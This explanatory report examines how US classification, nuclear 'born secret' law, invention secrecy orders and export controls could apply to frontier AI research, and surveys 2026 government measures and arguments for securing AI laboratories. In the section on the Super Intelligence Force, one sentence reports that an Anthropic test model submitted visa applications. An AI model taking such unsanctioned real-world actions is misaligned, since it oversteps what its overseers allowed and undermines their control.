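# Classifying frontier AI research under national security secrecy rules

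## How classification works and what "born secret" means

Frontier AI research produces the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most of the leading laboratories are American companies, and they mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Some writers and officials want the government to make part of that decision. They would protect the most sensitive results the way the United States protects nuclear weapon designs, with secrecy from the moment of discovery and background checks for laboratory staff. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat such rules, uses the nuclear secrecy statute as the ready precedent.

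The United States has two systems of official secrecy. Most government secrets fall under a presidential order and become classified only when an official decides to classify them. Nuclear secrets fall under an act of Congress that restricts them without any such decision and binds even people who have never worked for the government.

### Ordinary classification

Information is classified when the government has formally marked it as secret. Only people who have a clearance and need the information may see it. The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. The rules still applied in August 2026, when ISOO's director restated them in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

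Under the order, whose text appears in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, information becomes classified only if four conditions all hold:

- An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The subject falls into one of eight categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
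- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Few people have the authority to decide that information should be classified in the first place: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom these delegate the authority in writing. Many more people apply markings based on decisions already made. An employee who summarises a secret document, or who follows an agency's classification guide, carries the existing marking over to the new text and does not need that authority.

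Officials classify information as "Confidential" if they expect a leak to damage national security, "Secret" if they expect serious damage and "Top Secret" if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and must not classify the information at all if they have significant doubt about whether it needs classification.

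Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, nor may they classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Each classification decision needs an end date, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. People with lawful access may challenge a marking they think is wrong, and an interagency panel hears the last appeal short of the President. The appeals process is slow, and ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which were there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

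Whether AI research can be classified depends mainly on whether the government owns or controls it. The eight categories don't exclude machine learning, and an official could easily describe the damage that might result if a rival had some training method. But when a company pays for its own research and runs it on its own computers, the government neither owns nor controls the resulting information, so no official can classify it under the order, however sensitive it is. The government gains some control over private research when it pays for it. If a contractor's employee creates something that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

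### Restricted Data

Congress wrote the nuclear rules in 1946, extending the wartime bomb project's controls into peacetime. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how the first bill, Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945, tried to leave "basic scientific information" free and restrict only "related technical information". Legislators found the two hard to separate, and the final Act controlled both. Anyone drafting an equivalent for AI would face the same difficulty, since a single paper on training methods can be both science and engineering.

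The 1946 Act created the category Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it with small changes. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the term means "all data concerning" any of three subjects: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The term excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

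The definition applies regardless of who created the data, who paid, or whether any official has looked at them. Quist identifies two resulting features that he finds nowhere else in American law. First, information that fits the definition is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official act, which is what people mean by "born secret" or "born classified". Second, the information need not belong to the government. A private person who works out a bomb component at home has created Restricted Data. The Act does not forbid the work, but it does forbid telling anyone who lacks authority to hear it. Quist points out that the inventor, having no clearance, might not be allowed to keep the result.

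The government has used this authority over private work, though seldom in court. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the later 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four complied. The government has sued only one private party that refused such a request, *The Progressive* magazine, in 1979.

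Practice has since moved away from the strict doctrine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally determine in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. The department must then publish a notice of the determination, but the notice need not include any details. The first determination under the rule, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. Quist notes that the rule is awkward, because if the statute has already classified the information, the official can only recognise that fact or declassify it. Even so, a private inventor can now expect a named official to take responsibility for the decision, which the phrase "born secret" does not suggest.

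The born-secret doctrine combines two rules that a legislature could adopt separately: secrecy is automatic, and it covers private work. Mark and Scher describe an AI scheme in which Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify research, including research done outside government. This would be a large change from present law because it would remove the ownership condition, but officials would still have to decide what to classify, so it is not strictly speaking a born-secret rule.

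Restricted Data has no expiry date. The U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's powers over this information, to review the category continuously and release whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter and allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security. Congress loosened it in 1954 so that industry could build power reactors. For data that mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments decide together whether to publish, and the President settles any disagreement.

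The two departments can also move such data into a category misleadingly named Formerly Restricted Data. The data remains classified, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* points out, but military staff can read it with their ordinary clearances. That article, from about 2012, reported the Energy Secretary's complaint that weapon design details could not be moved back. The U.S. Code now lets the departments do this.

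Heavy penalties apply even to people who never signed a secrecy agreement. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who holds the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Passing them on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation carries up to life in prison. The lesser offence of disclosing the data with "reason to believe" that they will be used for either purpose carries up to ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data with hostile intent also carries up to life in prison.

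### Clearances, need-to-know and secure rooms

A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may be given classified information. To get access, the Obama White House order also requires the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that officials have determined that the person requires the information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore gives access to very few Top Secret files. If information is exceptionally vulnerable, it may be placed in a special access program, which only a few senior officials can set up. These programs limit access to a short list of people and have stricter rules than the classification level alone would require.

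Nuclear information has its own clearances. Quist describes the "Q", which gives full access, and the "L", which the Commission introduced under the 1954 Act so that people in industry could see the less sensitive material after a lighter check. American agencies grant clearances only to citizens, with few exceptions.

Classified work also needs approved premises. The strictest common kind is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for intelligence material too sensitive for ordinary Top Secret handling. Staff leave their phones outside, the walls keep sound in, and the computers connect only to approved networks. A laboratory that moved all its research into SCIFs would have to rebuild its offices and quite possibly the data centres where its model and experiments run.

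### Secrecy orders and export controls

Two older instruments can already restrict private work that the government never paid for, without any born-secret rule.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 operates through the patent system. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental, the Commissioner for Patents must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The owner may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. A person who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can also lose the patent application. The Act is a weak tool for controlling AI research because it applies only to inventors who seek a patent,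 and a company that wants to keep a training method secret has little reason to seek one.

Under export controls, a company needs a licence to send listed items to certain countries. The Commerce Department lists civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department lists military technology. The controls also apply inside the United States, through the rule on deemed exports. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it to that colleague's home country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has asylum. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

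This makes export control the closest existing tool to secrecy for a laboratory with an international staff. It has a large gap, though, because the Commerce Department's rules generally do not apply to published information. A company barred from sharing a method with a foreign employee may still be free to publish it. The State Department's rules have been tighter. Mark and Scher recount the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who complained that licensing encryption as a munition kept him from teaching his own algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it.

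### What could be secret in AI

Proposals to classify "AI research" can mean quite different things, depending on which of the following they cover.

- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, so protecting them is largely a matter of guarding files.
- Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or the resulting models more capable. Some are short enough to explain in a conversation, and a researcher who changes jobs takes them along.
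- Capability test results show what a model can do, for instance how well it finds flaws in software.
- Incident reports describe how a model misbehaved or how someone misused it, sometimes in enough detail to repeat the episode.
- Security arrangements are the measures a laboratory takes against theft and sabotage, and their known weak points.

When an agency tests a private model itself, the results are the government's own information, so ordinary classification can already cover them. A presidential order of June 2026 builds on this by directing several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Participation by developers is voluntary.

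Nuclear law also offers a narrower precedent for the last item on the list. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to protect details of how private reactor operators guarded their plants. It could not classify them, because its classification power covered only government programmes. Quist records that in 1980 Congress gave the commission a specific power over this "Safeguards Information". The information stays unclassified, but nobody may disclose it without authority. A similar statute could protect AI laboratories' security plans without restricting their research.

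### One discovery under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher at a private laboratory finds a way to train a frontier model with half the usual computation, and can describe the method in two pages. Whether the method is classified depends on which secrecy rules apply.

| | Who decides on secrecy | Who may know | What a leak can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The company | Anyone the company tells, within export rules | Dismissal, a civil suit; up to 10 years in prison for theft, 15 if it is meant to benefit a foreign government |
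| Invention secrecy order | The Commissioner for Patents, when a defence agency asks | People who knew before the order; others with permission | Up to 2 years in prison, a $10,000 fine, loss of the patent application |
| Classified contract work | An authorised official | Cleared people with a need-to-know | Loss of clearance and probably the job; up to 10 years under the Espionage Act, more for spying |
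| Born-secret law on the nuclear model | The statute itself, with a senior official confirming private cases | Cleared people with a need-to-know, which may exclude the discoverer | Up to 10 years in prison, or life with hostile intent |

If the method is a trade secret, the company may use, sell, share or publish it. The law protects the method only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and only against theft and broken promises. A competitor may freely use the same method if it finds it independently or works it out from the finished product. If the company posts the method online, it ends the secrecy without breaking the law.

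If the company files for a patent and a defence agency objects to publication, the government can impose an invention secrecy order. The company can keep using the method, because the order restricts only disclosure, but it needs permission to explain the method to a newly hired engineer. A second laboratory that makes the same discovery but doesn't file for a patent is under no order and can publish.

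Under a classified contract, the discovery starts out as government information. The researcher, who already has a clearance, reports it, and within 30 days an official classifies it, for example as Secret with a declassification date ten years away. From then on, the researcher may discuss it only with cleared colleagues on the project, on approved systems. If the same laboratory has an uncleared commercial team, that team may not see the two pages. If the team finds the method with company money and no help from the classified side, the order does not let any official classify what it found.

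A born-secret law would close that gap. Suppose Congress restricted all data concerning the training of models above a certain size. The method would be secret as soon as the researcher saw that it worked. The failed attempts before it would be secret too, because a definition that covers "all data concerning" a subject has no threshold of importance. The law would also bind the commercial team, the second laboratory, and a graduate student who had never heard of either. Each would have to recognise, from the wording of the statute alone, that sharing an ordinary-looking result with the wrong person was now a crime. Unlike a physicist handling plutonium, a programmer who has made a training run cheaper may not suspect that the work is restricted. Much would depend on how well Congress drew the definition.

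The company would still want to use the method in its products. The 1954 Act did not expressly provide for commercial access to Restricted Data, so the Commission had to create the Access Permit Program the following year. Quist describes this program, which let businesses obtain Restricted Data that had civil uses. An AI statute would need a similar program from its first day, because the firms that make the discoveries also sell the results.

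## What governments already keep secret or restrict in frontier AI

As of early December 2026, no published US statute or presidential order classifies frontier AI research as a category. Laboratories still decide what to publish from research they fund, within the limits of export control. Most of what the government keeps secret is its own work, especially its tests of what the models can do. It also intervened in private work at least once in 2026, and probably twice. In June it restricted two of Anthropic's models with an export-control letter, and in the autumn, according to press reports, it asked two companies to pause a line of research.

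### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, roughly how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The agencies also had to settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

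The order therefore keeps the tests secret but does not restrict the research. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn how its model performed without seeing the tasks. One reason for the secrecy is that a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would help attackers. Another is that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to pass them.

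The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. A public release could come later. The confidentiality terms mostly protect the developer, since they cover its intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders.

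The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. An official would find it hard to use that section to stop a laboratory from publishing a paper. But the limit applies only to that section and leaves the government's other powers, including export control, unchanged.

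The 60 days ended at the start of August. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers and would exempt cheaper AI software.

AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist replied that there was little to hide yet, because private laboratories know far more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, the framework mainly gives officials a head start on new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable defence of keeping test questions secret, but a weaker one for the rules on who should submit a model and what happens after submission, because those rules would give an attacker little help.

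In *The Many Open Questions*, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare on October 13, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title. Outsiders can't judge whether that is fair while the framework is unpublished, because it depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part.

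### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, imposing export controls on AI models through a letter to one company. The Biden administration had issued a general rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

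Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes temporary US export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any destination or any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees, presumably including some who had worked on the models. After about two weeks of negotiations, the department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began to restore access.

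This was export control, not classification. The letter did not limit what Anthropic's American staff could do with the models, require them to hold clearances, or make any research finding secret. But it reached a purely private product, which ordinary classification cannot do, and it took effect without a new statute or public rule. Because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign, a restriction on foreigners became a restriction on everyone for eighteen days.

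The settlement covered only those two models. Just Security warns that the department could do the same to any laboratory's next model, and argues that the department should publish general rules instead of leaving companies to guess what the rules are from letters sent to their competitors.

Export law may already restrict some work inside the laboratories, even when nobody has sent a letter. Just Security argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology, depending on what it contains, and the deemed-export rule would then apply when a foreign colleague reads it. Suppose a foreign employee tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon and gets a usable answer. The company may then have exported that information to the employee's home country, even though the model itself is not controlled and nobody intended to share anything.

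This makes compliance awkward, because the company can't know in advance what the model will produce. Firms in other industries can log who opened which file, and Just Security suggests that AI laboratories should log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses. The hardest cases involve military technology under the State Department's rules, where the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory may have to keep those employees away from certain weapons-related tests altogether. It is uncertain how far this reading would hold up, because it comes from commentators and not from a court or a published agency rule on AI outputs.

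### Vetting under Memorandum 11

About a week before the letter, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI technologies. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint tests of AI systems, better security for data centres and help with personnel vetting. The memorandum does not require companies to accept this help or employees to hold clearances.

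Some laboratories might want the government to run background checks on their job candidates. Most of them have their headquarters in California, where state law covers certain background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with its subject. If the government did the checking, it could withhold the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation.

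The Information reported, according to Just Security, that officials had earlier considered a much harsher measure that would bar foreign employees of American laboratories from access to frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June order. The report describes private discussions, and no published text contains such a bar. But the Commerce Department's letter had much the same effect at one company for a few weeks in June, so the idea matters to laboratories that recruit heavily abroad.

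Trump directed that a classified annex to the memorandum, on "sensitive national security issues," follow within 90 days. Its contents are unknown, so any statement about what the government has classified can cover only published law. The published memorandum instructs agencies, not private researchers, and an annex would probably do the same. It would also be difficult to prosecute researchers for breaking a rule they were not allowed to read.

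Other provisions of the memorandum will probably lead to more classified AI work without changing secrecy law. Officials must plan for advanced computing facilities with high security requirements, exchange data and models across agencies, and write methods for testing AI systems "at appropriate classification levels". Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless an agency head grants a waiver. A laboratory that sells to the military therefore has commercial reasons to cooperate even where it could legally refuse.

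### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Trump named it the Super Intelligence Force, using the term he now prefers for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

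Clayton's appointment has some bearing on secrecy because, as Director of National Intelligence, he oversees the intelligence agencies and sets government-wide standards for security clearances. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* relays a Washington Post report that those agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton himself expects rules to develop through dialogue, modeled on risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Financial supervisors see a great deal of confidential company information without making banking itself classified.

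The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, which makes the task force's report to Trump due around February 12, 2027. The report will reportedly cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Classification of research is not on that list, though a chapter on security could easily cover it. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

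So far the task force has focused more on getting information from laboratories than on keeping it secret. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not accept late notice of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, will build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require such reports. According to a White House account, participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

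A reporting system would give the government a growing collection of sensitive material about private models. Officials might classify their own analyses of it under the existing order, even though a company that reported an incident remained free to discuss it. The result would depend on the terms on which companies submit the material, which the White House has not announced.

Two later developments also rely on law enforcement and voluntary commitments. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own AI task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American AI technology against misuse by foreign states and criminals. The task force creates no new category of secret information. On December 3 members of the Super Intelligence Force met six companies that had signed a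 voluntary accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The closest thing to official secrecy over private AI research came to light in early December, and it seems to have been based on a request. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to switch to stronger encryption immediately. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. An official declined to name the companies, and the agency did not describe the weaknesses.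 In a joint statement, the NSA and two other offices said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

A day later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The report relies on anonymous sources (Techkoll, *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times*, 2026), and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). Techkoll also cites a Financial Times report that the companies' own unpublished findings had prompted the NSA's warning and that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a very widely used form of encryption.

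Some separate evidence comes from inside OpenAI, where chief research officer Mark Chen told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break encryption, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* says the company reportedly moved this research to a "need to know" basis without ending it. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI has not confirmed the message, and Chen may have acted for the company's own reasons rather than at the NSA's request.

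If the reports are accurate, two private companies ended up with something like a classified compartment, with a short list of people, a need-to-know rule and an intelligence agency observing, but without the legal force of classification. A company could refuse the request, and an employee who talked about a purely private finding would risk dismissal or a lawsuit but would not have disclosed classified information. The Atomic Energy Commission could cite a criminal statute when it asked *Scientific American* to cut an article in 1950, but the NSA has no comparable statute for mathematics.

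The request also did not stop all publication in the field. In the same week, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Its researchers had found the results with unreleased Claude models, and the company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security. The official who spoke about the NSA's warning said the warning concerned a different discovery. So someone at the companies or in government was already deciding which results could be published and which should stay secret, without any published standard.

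### Andreessen's account of 2024

If Marc Andreessen's account is right, officials in Washington had raised the idea of classifying AI methods well before this. Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, said on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* in December 2024 that he and his partner Ben Horowitz had held meetings with Biden administration officials that spring. He said the officials expected a few large companies to dominate AI under close government control, and advised against funding start-ups. When he objected that the mathematics was already taught everywhere, by his account, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

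Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, responded on *The Ezra Klein Show* in March 2025 to Andreessen's complaints. He said he had met Andreessen once, and he pointed to the administration's record of supporting competition in AI.

Andreessen's story deserves some caution because he had a financial interest in the outcome, had by then backed Trump, and offered no supporting document. The remark, if someone made it, also overstated what happened to physics, since the Atomic Energy Act heavily restricted some fields but left most physics open. The account is better evidence that officials had the nuclear precedent in mind than that they had a plan. No public order to classify AI mathematics followed.

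### China

China has a broader secrecy statute. Its revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect in May 2024, lists science and technology among the areas that can contain state secrets. People whose jobs give them access to such secrets need approval to travel abroad, and their work and travel remain restricted for a time after they leave those jobs. The revision also added protection for "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but would still do harm if released. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. These measures do not classify all frontier AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, along with papers on how they built them. The reported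 travel limits cover what researchers might say privately abroad, which may include failed experiments and future plans that never appear in a paper.

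## The case for classifying to keep a lead over rivals

The best-known argument for stricter secrecy in the United States is about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security.

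Aschenbrenner thinks American laboratories are producing what will soon be the country's most important defence secrets but guarding them like ordinary business software. If he is right, China can take the results of American research about as fast as Americans produce them, and spending more on chips and data centres will not preserve the American lead.

### Why a lead would need secrecy

The argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, systems much smarter than any human. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later essay in the series, he predicts that whoever gets superintelligence first could do decades of military research in a few years.

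Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader disable a rival's nuclear weapons. The rest of his argument depends on this forecast. If AI improves armies only gradually, a stolen training method is mostly a commercial loss, which would hardly justify putting programmers under the secrecy rules that apply to bomb designers.

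Rivals could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner did not think the weights of 2024 models were worth much to China. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research, because the thief could run many copies and catch up quickly. Algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, since the laboratories are already developing the methods they will use to train such a model.

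He estimates that these secrets are worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. In his estimate, better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year, which compounds to about 10 over two years and 100 over four. He thinks American export controls on chips have perhaps tripled China's computing costs, so by his figures the secrets matter far more than the chips.

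This calculation values the secrets as if the rival would discover nothing on its own. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three fairly simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and they take this as proof that a few ideas can be worth that much. But DeepSeek apparently did not steal the techniques, and it published them. Secrecy protects only the part of a lead that comes from ideas rivals would not soon find themselves, and that part may be much smaller than a factor of 100.

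Some critics doubt that stolen methods would help China without the practical skill that engineers gain from training large models. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese companies already have this skill, and that someone could explain the missing methods in a one-hour call. He is probably right about the skill, but engineers that skilled will also work out some of the methods themselves.

Aschenbrenner argues for government involvement because he thinks private laboratories could not stop China if it made stealing their models its top priority. He concedes that some private firms keep secrets very well. Trading firms, for example, protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour, and he thinks laboratories could stop ordinary industrial spying by copying such firms. One security expert told him that China would probably still get the weights even after a private crash programme,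 and that bringing the odds of theft below 10% would take something like a government project. Only the state can threaten leakers with prison, vet staff as intrusively as it vets intelligence officers, and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how foreign spies work. Aschenbrenner admits that the US government's own record is not perfect, and his list of hacks by states includes the theft of 22 million of its security clearance files.

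Aschenbrenner also offers a precedent from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly, had no published figures to check his against, and concluded that it would not work. The German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. But Fermi withheld his measurements voluntarily, years before the Atomic Energy Act, so even if Aschenbrenner is right, the episode supports secrecy without showing that it has to be compulsory.

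### Locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner offers the following measures as a sample of what protection against a hostile state would take:

- Data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases. This applies to the computers that run finished models as well as those that train them.
- SCIFs for all research staff.
- Security clearances, with much harsher vetting than usual, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring.
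- Strict separation between teams, so that people learn only the secrets they need.
- "Substantially reduced freedoms to leave" for staff.
- Approval from several people before anyone runs code.
- Close inspection of hardware suppliers, encryption built into the chips, and very little reliance on outside software.
- Continual test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

He thinks this is feasible because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works. He would still put every researcher in a SCIF. He recommends a report by the research institute RAND as the best public guide to protecting weights, but its lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that even the highest of the report's five security levels does not require the whole organisation to work in a SCIF. Most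 laboratory work does not need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

The two men disagree partly because they want to protect different things. A laboratory can keep most of its staff away from the weights, but Aschenbrenner also wants to protect methods, and restricting access to those disrupts far more people.

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, so the United States has no real lead. They point out that American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can and do. A discovery at a private laboratory might therefore help China's military before it helps America's.

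They want the National Security Agency to help every frontier laboratory with its security, and the government to brief the laboratories regularly on foreign threats. They also want new data centres in remote places, because teams studying the problem had tentatively concluded that nobody could upgrade an existing one to the necessary standard. They want a better way to vet staff than an ordinary clearance. Officials told them that the Top Secret process is too slow and ignores useful information publicly available online. The government could instead certify faster private background checks, probably through an executive order that also lets laboratories hire and dismiss people based on the results.

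Harris and Harris don't think good defences would be enough, because an attacker who cannot steal a model from a secure data centre can wreck the building, wait for the laboratory to move its work somewhere less secure, and steal the model there. Former special forces operators described an attack costing under $30,000 that could shut a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Harris and Harris therefore want any national project to run offensive operations against rival projects, and accept that this could lead to escalation.

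Much of this is hard to check because the interviewees are mostly anonymous and the published report has long redactions. The report's statement that China knows all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets is a recommended assumption, made without specific information about which Chinese companies received them.

People can also believe that China is taking American AI research and still oppose classifying it. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading this research every night. Yet Andreessen says he objected when officials talked about classifying the mathematics of AI.

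### Speed, and time for safety

Closed networks, vetting and separated teams all slow research down. Aschenbrenner replies that they do more harm to a single company than to the country. If proper security slows research by 10%, a laboratory that adopts it alone loses ground to its competitors, so none of them wants to go first. The laboratories would stay level with each other if they all adopted it, and the country would keep what they discover. He argues that America would gain a better lead from progress at 90% of the old speed that stays in the country than from faster progress that China steals at once.

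This is a good argument for making every laboratory follow the same rules, but a weaker one for his particular rules, because he compares near-perfect secrecy with total theft. Some secrets would leak despite the rules, and rivals would fail to get others even without them. The 10% is only an illustration, and SCIFs for everyone might slow research far more. Harris and Harris agree that security is worth some delay, but they warn that falling behind because of clumsy rules is as bad as falling behind because of theft. They want the government to help pay for tools that make secure research less cumbersome.

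Aschenbrenner adds that accepting some delay to research now would prevent a worse delay later. He expects the government to crack down eventually, and thinks research will suffer much more if laboratories have to adopt extreme measures all at once.

Aschenbrenner doubts that the United States would stay ahead if its secrets leaked, though some people who expect leaks think it would. He writes that China builds faster, and that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If both countries had the same methods, the one with more electricity and data centres could win.

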